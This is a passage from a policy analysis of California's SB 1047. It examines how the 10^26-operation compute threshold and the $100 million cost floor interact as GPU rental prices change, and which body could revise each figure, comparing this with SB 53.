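Heim and Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of Hooker's evidence. They say more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to improve its abilities, and greater abilities tend to increase risk. None of these relationships is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They disagree with Hooker about what follows. They think a compute threshold should determine which developers have to notify a regulator and test their models, and the test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment only if it does.

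Compute suits this limited purpose partly because a developer can estimate it before training, which is why lawmakers chose it. A cloud provider can also check it without learning how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will normally get a weaker model, unless it also finds better methods.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Dangerous abilities would therefore probably appear first in models above the threshold. The article was written when GPT-4 was current. DeepSeek-V3 later caught up with the leading models without clearly passing them, which is consistent with the article's argument but suggests that others can catch up cheaply.

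This reply works better for harmless large models than for dangerous small ones. Developers would have to do some unnecessary testing on harmless models above the threshold, but dangerous models below it may not be tested at all. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and say that other regulation would only partly address those risks. They also want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute, including rules against discrimination in hiring and education. On that point they are closer to Newsom and Ng than the argument over SB 1047 might suggest.

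#### Whether SB 1047 used it that way

SB 1047 only partly followed this approach. Test results helped determine whether a developer could release a covered model, but the bill required a shutdown capability, protection against theft and annual audits regardless of the results.

Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. SB 1047's limited duty exemption allowed something similar until the Assembly committee removed it in June. The bill's "reasonable care" standard might still have let the developer of a harmless model take lighter precautions, but the developer would still have needed audits and a safety protocol. Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, but SB 1047 imposed heavier duties than President Biden's order at the same number of operations.

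#### The alternatives

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold:

| What it measures | Example | When it is known | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Can miss small companies with influential models |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Estimated before training | Predicts risk poorly |
| The model | Results on a test of hacking skills | After training | Experts may not agree on which tests to trust |
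| The effect on society | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not have the figures |

They found thresholds based on a model's risks or effects promising, but not yet fully practical. They concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it might work best as an initial filter. They preferred it to monetary cost, which they considered difficult to calibrate across developers. (They described SB 1047 as having a $100 million threshold and did not mention its compute condition, so they did not evaluate the two together.)

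Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts as the field changes. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. This could catch an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. It would not have suited SB 1047's first duties, which applied before training, because a developer could not yet know where its model would rank. It would also select some models every year even if none were dangerous.

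The European Union's AI Act is a more workable compromise. It uses 10^25 operations as the default threshold, but regulators can also consider test results, the number of users and other evidence. A scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. SB 1047 gave California no comparable way to cover an individual model below its thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports using compute as a first filter, but its median projection is 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them could be well behind the most capable models by then, and a regulator would have less time to examine each one.

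### Why the cost floor does not answer the objection

A model must meet both conditions to be covered, so the cost condition can only narrow the set of covered models and cannot add a dangerous model that the compute threshold missed. DeepSeek-V3 used too few operations to meet the definition, and the $100 million condition would also have excluded it.

The $100 million floor would also have prevented the most obvious fix, lowering the compute threshold, from working. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times 10^24 operations, but it would have been exempt even under a 10^24 threshold because its computing power was worth less than $6 million.

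Among models above the compute threshold, the bill covers only those whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It could cover one model and exempt an identical one only because the second developer started training when compute was cheaper, although both models could do the same damage.

Heim and Koessler list the close link between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds, because a high enough threshold already exempts developers with small budgets. That link also makes a separate cost condition largely redundant for identifying dangerous models, and any difference it does make depends on the rental market for compute. To cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train, the Legislature would have needed to add another criterion, such as a test of the model's abilities, joined to the compute threshold by "or".

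## What falling compute prices do to the threshold

The effective threshold can be written in terms of the price of a single operation:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and (cost floor ÷ price per operation)

The two conditions coincide when the second figure is also 10^26, which gives the crossover price:

$100,000,000 ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations

At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without taking on any duties, and at 25 cents the limit would rise to 4 × 10^26.

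The table converts this into a rental price per GPU-hour for several chips, based on their peak 16-bit speeds and the same method as the earlier H100 example. The A100 is from the NVIDIA generation before the H100. The B200 and B300 are from the later Blackwell generation, and their assumed speed is 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | Crossover at 20% utilisation | At 40% | At 60% |
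|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 | $0.22 an hour | $0.45 | $0.67 |
| H100 | 10^15 | $0.72 | $1.44 | $2.16 |
| B200 or B300 | 2.25 × 10^15 | $1.62 | $3.24 | $4.86 |

The inflation adjustment for 2026 would have raised the crossover for a Blackwell chip at 40 per cent utilisation to $3.34.

### The estimates made in 2024

About two months before the bill had a cost floor, Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what 10^26 operations would cost. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, rented at a bulk rate of $2 an hour:

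10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million GPU-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

For A100s, which cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, Clark assumed 60 per cent utilisation and a price of 80 cents per GPU-hour, which comes to 148 million GPU-hours and $119 million. In his June post on thezvi, Mowshowitz rounded Clark's first cost estimate to $70 million and gave the second as $110 million, lower than the $119 million Clark's assumptions produce.

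Clark's two estimates fall on either side of $100 million, and small changes in his assumptions change them substantially. Using 16-bit arithmetic doubles the H100 estimate to $139 million. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, also from 2024, assumed $1 an hour for an A100, which would raise Clark's second estimate to $148 million.

Clark also multiplied his H100 figure by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster problems, and reached $104 million. SB 1047 appears to have excluded abandoned runs, so a developer could not have counted all of the extra 50 per cent. The developer might have been able to count hours that chips lost to faults during the successful run.

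The 8-bit assumption matters most, and it was optimistic. An H100's peak speed doubles at 8 bits, but a real training run may not go twice as fast. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for V3, and its reported hours imply about 1.23 × 10^18 useful operations per GPU-hour, compared with the 2.88 × 10^18 Clark assumed. At DeepSeek's rate, 10^26 operations would take 81 million GPU-hours and cost $162 million at $2 an hour. This is one company's run on a modified chip, but it suggests that the 16-bit figures are the safer guide to what developers achieved in 2024.

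Mowshowitz used these estimates to forecast that the cost would fall below $100 million in 2024. He added that Clark expected NVIDIA's upcoming B100 chips to cut it much further.

### H100 prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 price series. One gives the 25th to 75th percentile range for one-year contracts. The other is a composite index that gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. The table converts both into the cost of 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation.

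| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Composite index, per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $184–229 million | $6.62 | $460 million |
| January–March 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $174–215 million | $5.78 | $401 million |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $153–174 million | $4.77 | $331 million |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $132–146 million | $3.91 | $272 million |
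| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $101–135 million | $2.84 | $197 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $139–188 million | $2.80 | $194 million |

Mowshowitz was right that prices were falling, but his forecast for 2024 was wrong on these assumptions. In October 2025 the lower end of the contract range came within a cent of the crossover, and then it rose.

The forecast does no better with Clark's 8-bit assumption and contract prices. Under those assumptions, 10^26 operations already cost $76–87 million in the second quarter of 2024, so the cost floor would have raised the threshold above 10^26 operations from the day Wiener added it. The 8-bit figure falls to about $100 million at the end of 2024 only at on-demand prices, which SemiAnalysis recorded at $2.85 to $3.15 an hour at that time.

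#### Why prices rose

SemiAnalysis reports that the hourly price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38 per cent, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 prices to drop considerably as Blackwell chips became available. The firm attributes the increase to demand for coding agents, open models, and image and video generation. Memory also became much more expensive. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed new data centres as a result.

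The composite index hardly moved over the same months. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their posted prices only occasionally, so they often lag behind the prices that large customers negotiate. In March 2026 customers could not get on-demand capacity at the posted price because providers had sold out.

Chip rental prices kept rising through the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation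 chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. NVIDIA benefits when people believe its old chips hold their value, but the independent price series also show rents rising.

### List prices, reserved prices and discounts

By late 2026 the price of an H100 depended heavily on how a customer bought it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed rentals from the newer cloud companies. The Lium price and the two medians come from Sarı, and the prices for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, come from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026). The costs again assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation.

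| H100 price, October or November 2026 | Per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand at Lium, a low-cost provider | $1.79 | $124 million |
| Completed rentals | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Median reserved price | $3.26 | $226 million |
| Median on-demand price | $3.92 | $272 million |
| AWS, prepaid block | $5.97 | $415 million |
| AWS, on-demand | $6.88 | $478 million |

The most expensive way of renting the chip costs almost four times as much as the cheapest, but in every row the run costs more than the indexed floor of $103 million. A developer with a run of just over 10^26 operations would therefore have been covered at any of these prices. Sarı also found that spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, was typically 46 per cent cheaper than on-demand for the group of chips that includes the H100. That discount would bring the median on-demand price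 down to about $2.11 an hour, or $146 million for the run.

The choice of price measure would have mattered more a year earlier. In October 2025, a training run priced at the 25th-percentile contract rate would have exceeded the $100 million floor by less than $1 million, and slightly better utilisation would have brought it below. Priced on the composite index, the same run would have cost almost twice the floor.

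Mowshowitz's later prediction that the cost would fall below $100 million by January 2027 also looks unlikely, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. It could still come true for a developer that gets the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic, since 34.7 million GPU-hours at $2.74 per hour cost $95 million.

### Newer chips

Compute usually gets cheaper because new chips do more work per hour. Situational Awareness observed in 2024 that operations per dollar improved "somewhat" with each NVIDIA generation. A B200 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so if both rented for the same hourly price, 10^26 operations would cost less than half as much on the B200.

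By November 2026, rental prices had offset most of that advantage. Sarı's median on-demand prices were $7.99 an hour for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost $247 million on B200s and $288 million on B300s, close to the $272 million on H100s. Reserved B300s were much cheaper at $5.02 an hour, which would bring the total to $155 million. But the one developer whose B300 figures appeared earlier reached only about 20 per cent utilisation, which would double these costs.

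Blackwell prices have also moved abruptly. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that one index of B200 prices rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, passing the crossover of $3.34. Suppose a developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on B200s at 40 per cent utilisation and priced it with that index. If the run had started in early March, the computing power would have been worth $86 million and the model exempt, but six weeks later it would have been worth $183 million and the model covered.

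At March contract prices for H100s, the same run would cost $167 million or more. A developer trying to avoid the bill's duties would have had reason to use the B200 index instead, and the state would have had reason to object.

Government policy can also change the price. An index of B300 prices rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 within a month. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) links the fall to new American export rules, which left Asian data centres trying to sell capacity they had meant for Chinese customers.

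### Indexing the floor to consumer prices

Because the bill indexed the $100 million to consumer prices, the effective threshold rises for two reasons when compute gets cheaper. Starting from the crossover price, after *n* years it is:

10^26 × (1 + inflation)^n ÷ (1 − annual fall in the price of compute)^n

The next table shows this calculation for five years with 3 per cent inflation. The two rates of decline are assumptions chosen to show a slow fall and a fast one.

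| After five years | Compute 10% cheaper each year | Compute 30% cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 10^18 operations | $0.59 | $0.17 |
| Effective threshold if the floor stays at $100 million | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| Effective threshold if the floor follows consumer prices, to $116 million | 2.0 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Effective threshold if the floor follows compute prices | 10^26 (floor of $59 million) | 10^26 (floor of $17 million) |

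Indexing to consumer prices adds 16 per cent to the threshold in both columns. The falling price of compute adds much more, 69 per cent in one column and almost 500 per cent in the other. Deleting the inflation clause would therefore have done little to slow the bill's weakening.

The clause also makes the cost floor matter sooner. If an H100-hour starts at $2 and compute gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, the cost of 10^26 operations falls below a fixed floor after about three years and one month, and below an indexed floor about eight months earlier. If compute gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, the cost falls below both floors within a year, less than a month apart.

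There is a reasonable case for indexing the $100 million threshold to inflation. After five years of 3 per cent inflation, $100 million buys only what $86 million bought at the start. Without indexing, companies could eventually cross the threshold only because wages and rents had risen. Indexing keeps the threshold constant in real terms, which a legislator would want if the aim is to exempt developers with small budgets.

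#### An index of compute prices

If the dollar floor had followed compute prices down, the effective threshold would have stayed where it started, but a fixed number of operations would have done the same thing more simply. In the 30 per cent column, the adjusted floor falls to $17 million, which a well-funded startup could spend on one model. That would have broken Wiener's promise to small developers. The Legislature could hold constant either the amount of compute or the amount of money, and once the price falls below the crossover, the two choices would cover different models.

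Such an index would also have been hard to write in 2024, because it would need to track the price per operation, and most published series track the price per GPU-hour. If H100 rents stayed flat while developers moved to chips that did twice the work for the same rent, an H100 index would show no change even though the cost of training had halved. An index that averaged all chips would rise when customers switched to faster, more expensive ones, even if the price per operation had not risen.

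Our World in Data's long-run series of hardware prices, *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), adjusts for inflation, but it uses purchase prices and 32-bit speeds. It leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, which cloud customers pay for through the rental price.

Better reference prices have since begun to appear. In late 2026 S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for four NVIDIA chips, from the H100 to the B300. The assessments cover on-demand and interruptible rentals, but not the long contracts that a large training run would normally use. Exchanges have also planned futures contracts tied to GPU rental indexes. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that regulators had not yet approved them and that the federal commodities regulator was asking for public comment on compute futures. It is unclear whether computing time is standardised enough to trade like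 a commodity, and a legislature choosing an index would face the same problem.

### Why the leaders could stay covered

Falling prices raise the effective threshold, but they also let the leading companies afford larger runs. In the table's fast case, where compute gets 30 per cent cheaper each year and inflation is 3 per cent, the effective threshold grows by 47 per cent a year (1.03 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.47). A company already above the threshold will move further above it every year if its largest run grows faster than that.

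Suppose a leader trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in the starting year and doubles its compute annually. That is slow compared with the 4.1-fold growth that Andreessen Horowitz cited in its letter against the bill. After five years the leader uses 6.4 × 10^27 operations, worth about $1.1 billion, and is more than nine times over the threshold. Other companies could by then repeat the leader's older runs at the new price:

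| Leader's run that the follower repeats in year five | Operations | Cost in year five | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 2 × 10^26 | $34 million | No |
| Year 1 | 4 × 10^26 | $67 million | No |
| Year 2 | 8 × 10^26 | $134 million | Yes |
| Year 5 | 6.4 × 10^27 | $1.1 billion | Yes |

The compute threshold alone would cover all four runs. The cost floor exempts followers four or five years behind, but not those three years behind. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the leader's older models turned out to be dangerous. If compute gets only 10 per cent cheaper each year, even the year 0 run costs $118 million in year five, just above the indexed floor, so no follower in the table is exempt.

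Companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so the evidence about real companies is less clear. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include running models for customers, so we can't use them to work out the size of any one training run. Still, a $103 million run would be a small expense for Anthropic, about a quarter of 1 per cent of a year's spending at that pace.

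A large budget does not guarantee a run above 10^26 operations, however. According to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whatever the rental price. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* uses around 10^26 operations as a round figure for later frontier models in a historical comparison. If those models were really that close to the threshold, the rental price would matter for them too.

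### How far the threshold could have moved

The price data cannot show when the cost floor would have replaced 10^26 operations as the effective threshold, because that depends on the chip, the contract, the number format and the month. They do limit how far the floor could have raised the threshold so far. The lowest price above, relative to a chip's speed, is $2.31 an hour for a B200 in early March 2026. At that price, the indexed $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, or 2.9 × 10^26 if 8-bit arithmetic had doubled the work done per hour.

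At 40 per cent utilisation and with either number format, a model trained with more than 3 × 10^26 operations would thus have been covered at every price listed above. A model trained with 10^27 operations would have fallen below the $100 million floor only if the price dropped to about a tenth of the crossover, or roughly 15 cents an hour for an H100. Between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer's duties could have depended on which price index it used and the month it started training.

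## Who could change each number, and why the dollar floor was left to the Legislature

From 2027, a state agency would have revised SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations every year. Only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million floor, apart from the automatic adjustment for inflation. If computing prices had fallen so far that the floor alone determined which models the bill covered, the agency could not have lowered it.

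### The power to revise the compute figures

The power dates from the Assembly amendments of June 2024. Under the earlier text, the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance on how to tell whether a model was covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced that guidance with regulations, which would have changed the definition of a covered model.

Wiener abolished the Division in August and gave the task to the existing Government Operations Agency. Calvin wrote that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He listed the Division's three most important responsibilities as revising the compute threshold, safety guidance, and rules for auditors.

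The final text, as copied in AGORA, required the agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. They had to set one compute threshold for initial training and another for fine-tuning. The updated definition had to:

- reflect technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards
- apply to models that posed a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms.

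In developing the regulations, the agency had to take into account:

- the computing power used to train any covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation.

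The June proposal and the final text differed in several ways:

| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the regulations | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Role of the Board of Frontier Models | Supervised the Division | Had to approve each regulation |
| Members of the Board | 5 | 9 |
| Models the definition should reach | Those posing the "greatest risk" | Those posing "significant risk" |
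| Dollar amounts the agency could not change | $100 million | $100 million and $10 million |

The change from "greatest" to "significant" risk could have affected the threshold. "Greatest" is a comparison, so the Division could have raised the threshold each time larger and more dangerous models appeared. Under the final wording, the agency would have had trouble justifying an increase while models near the old threshold still posed a significant risk, even if newer models posed a greater one.

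The first factor on the list concerned only covered models. If researchers found that a model trained with 10^25 operations could help make a biological weapon, the agency would not have had to consider the finding under that factor, but it could still have relied on it as scientific literature.

The agency could have chosen a different number of operations, but it could not have changed what the law measured by adding a test of a model's abilities or restoring the similar-performance clause that Wiener had deleted.

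The definition also did not specify what would happen to existing models when the agency lowered a threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 operations, worth $111 million, and the agency set the threshold at 7.5 × 10^25 for 2027. Read literally, the new definition would cover this model. Its developer could start annual audits, but could no longer write a safety protocol before training.

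### The Board of Frontier Models

In June the committee recognised that it was giving one office, the Division, a great deal of influence. The Division would decide which developers the bill covered and help determine how strictly the state enforced it. The committee created the Board to supervise the Division, and wanted members with different perspectives so that the work stayed "fair and free of bias".

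By August the Board had nine seats. The Governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members.

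Members could not have a financial interest in any company the Board regulated. That would probably have excluded employees and shareholders of companies training covered models, so the industry seat might have gone to someone from a smaller firm. The bill also barred members from taking instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could remove them at will.

No regulation could take effect without the Board's approval. If the Board rejected the agency's first proposal, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

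### Why the committee wanted a revisable compute figure

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for allowing changes. The threshold might prove too high if a model trained with 10^25 operations one day became capable of causing a critical harm, or too low if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless.

In the second case, the committee wrote, testing such models rigorously might make no sense in five years, when others had been trained with 10^27, 10^28 or 10^29 operations. It thought an update would then be worthwhile, if only to avoid overwhelming the Division.

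The committee's concern about fine-tuning was more immediate, because OpenAI's figure of 200,000 tokens suggested that far less than 3 × 10^25 operations could change a model's behaviour. The committee expected evidence to emerge about how much compute a model needed to acquire harmful abilities, and hoped the same evidence would show how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe.

These are good reasons for letting someone revise the numbers, since lawmakers in 2024 had no measurements linking 10^26 operations to a particular danger. But these reasons alone do not explain why the same office should not be able to revise the $100 million floor.

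### What the record says about the dollar floor

The committee described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained" because of the criteria for an update and because the Division could not change the cost threshold. If training a 10^26 model came to cost less than $100 million, and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms, the threshold might "need to be updated through legislative action".

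The criteria were a weak constraint, since technological developments and scientific literature could support many different numbers. The fixed dollar amount was much firmer because only future legislation could change it. It also helped the committee defend the bill. The committee's first reason for calling the requirements "not onerous" was that they applied only to models costing over $100 million.

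Supporters of the bill repeated the assurance. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states twice that the Government Operations Agency could not change the monetary thresholds. Thezvi wrote that the bill would not apply to anyone below those thresholds, and that this could not change "without passing another law".

Calvin's reason for locking a dollar figure concerned the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, not the $100 million floor. He explained that no government agency could change the fine-tuning floor, so smaller fine-tuning runs would "never produce obligations under the bill". Wiener's promise to spare startups, reported by Transformer, explains why he wanted a $100 million floor, but not why he would prevent an agency from changing it.

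The record therefore supports the view that the floor was fixed to limit the regulator's discretion and to reassure developers. Other explanations are inferences. Wiener may have thought that small companies would put little trust in a promise that an official could withdraw a year later. Legislators may have regarded 10^26 as a technical estimate and $100 million as a political choice about whom to burden. They may also have thought that a dollar figure needed no updating beyond the inflation clause.

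Distrust of a new regulator is another plausible motive. In July, Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries, an AI company's chief executive, who objected to "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". His complaint shows one kind of opposition to the bill, but it can't explain the committee's decision, because he was talking about safety standards rather than thresholds and the committee had fixed the dollar floor a month earlier.

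### How far the agency could move the threshold

The effective threshold is the larger of the compute figure and the number of operations that $100 million buys. The agency could therefore raise the threshold as far as the criteria allowed, but could not lower it below what $100 million buys.

The table applies three possible compute figures to H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier examples. It uses the dollar floor before any adjustment for inflation.

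| Price per H100-hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold if the agency sets 10^25 | If it keeps 10^26 | If it sets 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 | 1.44 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $2 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $4 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $14.40 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

If an hour of GPU time cost $2, an agency that cut the compute figure by 90 per cent would have lowered the effective threshold by only 28 per cent, because the $100 million floor would still have applied. At $1 an hour, the cut would have had no effect, because the floor already set the effective threshold.

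The agency's power to lower the compute threshold still had some use. At $2, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations meets the cost condition but falls short of 10^26. The agency could have covered it by lowering the threshold to 7.5 × 10^25.

#### The 10^25 model

The agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the $100 million floor, so it could not have brought under the bill the model that the committee gave as its first reason for granting that power. A training run of that model's size, 10^25 operations, takes about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. At the one-year contract prices of spring 2024, when the committee was considering the bill, the same run would have cost roughly $15 million to $17 million.

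The result does not depend on these assumptions about chips, because 10^25 operations cost a tenth as much as 10^26 on the same hardware at the same price. A 10^25 model can exceed the $100 million floor only if a 10^26 model costs more than $1 billion, and none of the 2024 estimates described earlier came close to that. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that models above 10^26 would cost at least $100 million to develop. At that minimum, a 10^25 model would cost about $10 million.

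Later prices would not have changed this. The highest H100 price in the previous section was $6.88 an hour, for on-demand rental from AWS in late 2026. At that price, a developer could still buy about 2.2 × 10^25 operations for the indexed floor of $103 million, or just under 1.1 × 10^25 at only 20 per cent utilisation.

GPT-4, the committee's example of an existing model, would probably have fallen below the $100 million threshold too, since estimates by Cottier and colleagues suggest that its training run would have cost about $80 million at cloud prices.

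The committee saw that the dollar floor might one day exempt dangerous models trained with 10^26 operations, and said the Legislature might then have to act. It does not seem to have noticed that the floor already excluded the 10^25-operation model in its example. To cover such a model, the Legislature would have had to lower the dollar figure immediately or let the agency do so.

#### Raising the threshold

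The agency had far more room to exempt models. If it had set the compute figure at 10^27, a developer could have used almost $1.4 billion of computing power, at $2 per H100-hour, without having any duties under the bill. The criteria would have made that figure hard to defend if models of that size posed a significant risk, and the Board could have refused to approve it. Still, the bill guaranteed only that training runs worth less than $100 million would be exempt, not that any particular larger run would be covered.

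#### Fine-tuning

The Division initially had much more freedom over fine-tuning. In June the fine-tuning test had no cost condition, so it could have set the threshold at any number of operations that met the criteria and acted on the committee's concern that small amounts of fine-tuning might make a model dangerous.

In August, Wiener's $10 million floor removed most of the agency's freedom to lower the threshold. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so the agency could have lowered the effective threshold no further than about a quarter of its original level. Fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, takes roughly one H100-hour and costs about $2, so no regulation could have made the person who ran it a developer under the bill.

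This protected users of open models from a sudden loss of their exemption. It also left the original developer responsible for more of what other people did with its model, even if the agency later found that the fine-tuner was better able to prevent the harm.

### The case for leaving the floor to legislators

Predictability is the best argument for the fixed floor. A company that expected to spend $30 million on computing power for a model could plan several years ahead without tracking the agency's annual regulations. It could tell investors that only a new statute would bring the model under the bill. If the agency could have lowered the floor to $20 million, the company might have needed lawyers and a safety protocol before training the same model.

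The other argument for leaving the dollar floor to the Legislature is that voters can hold legislators responsible for a decision to regulate companies with much smaller budgets. Such a decision affects who can afford to compete, and officials who specialise in AI risk may give that effect less weight than legislators would.

But the compute figure also determines who has duties, and the Legislature was willing to let an agency change it. The two choices are consistent if the dollar floor is seen as a limit on the agency's authority. Legislators would exempt models that cost less than $100 million to train, and the agency would use its expertise to decide which of the rest to cover.

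The Legislature could instead have set the boundary in operations, for example by barring the agency from going below 10^25. The agency could then have covered the committee's example, but as compute got cheaper, smaller companies would also have been exposed to regulation. The dollar boundary protects those companies, as promised, but it prevents the agency from covering capable models that are cheap to train.

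### The case against

A legislature may take too long to respond to a change in AI. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it almost eight months later. Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, did not reach the governor until September 2025. During that period, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the leading ones, trained with computing power that the company valued at less than $6 million.

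The committee's plan would probably have added to the delay. The committee envisioned legislation after 10^26 operations had come to cost less than $100 million and models of that size had proved broadly capable of critical harms. Developers could already have released such models by then, and if they had published the weights, a new law could not have recalled the copies.

Thezvi objected to the cost floor before the committee decided who could change it. The revision rules strengthened his objection, because the agency could respond to progress in training methods only while the models still cost more than $100 million to train.

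The Legislature could have kept control of the dollar floor and still prepared for a change by letting the agency lower it within a fixed range, for instance to no less than $50 million, or by requiring a prompt report if the floor was exempting dangerous models. SB 1047 had neither provision. The June text required the Division to publish the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts each year, but the final version did not.

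### What SB 53 did with the two numbers

Wiener used a similar division of power in an early version of SB 53, which mainly required developers to publish information about their safety practices. The July 2025 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation, using model capabilities or a company's resources as well as compute.

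The Attorney General could not use that power to cover developers that were less well-resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal, and only a new law could cover them. This restriction resembles SB 1047's fixed floor, but it included a way to alert legislators.

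The July draft also required the Attorney General to consider practical factors that SB 1047 had left out: how simple a definition was to apply, whether developers could tell before training that it covered them, and whether outsiders could verify whether it did. SB 1047's cost condition would have been hard for outsiders to verify because it depended on the developer's own assessment of a market price.

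At the July hearing, the committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), by September the threshold had risen to $500 million and the Attorney General could no longer change the definition. The committee attributed these and other changes to opponents' concerns.

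| | Compute figure | Money test | Who could change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 | $100 million of computing power for one model | The agency could change the compute figure, and the Legislature either one |
| SB 53, July 2025, with the committee's amendments | 10^26 | $100 million in annual revenue | The Attorney General, within limits |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue, for the stricter duties | The Legislature |

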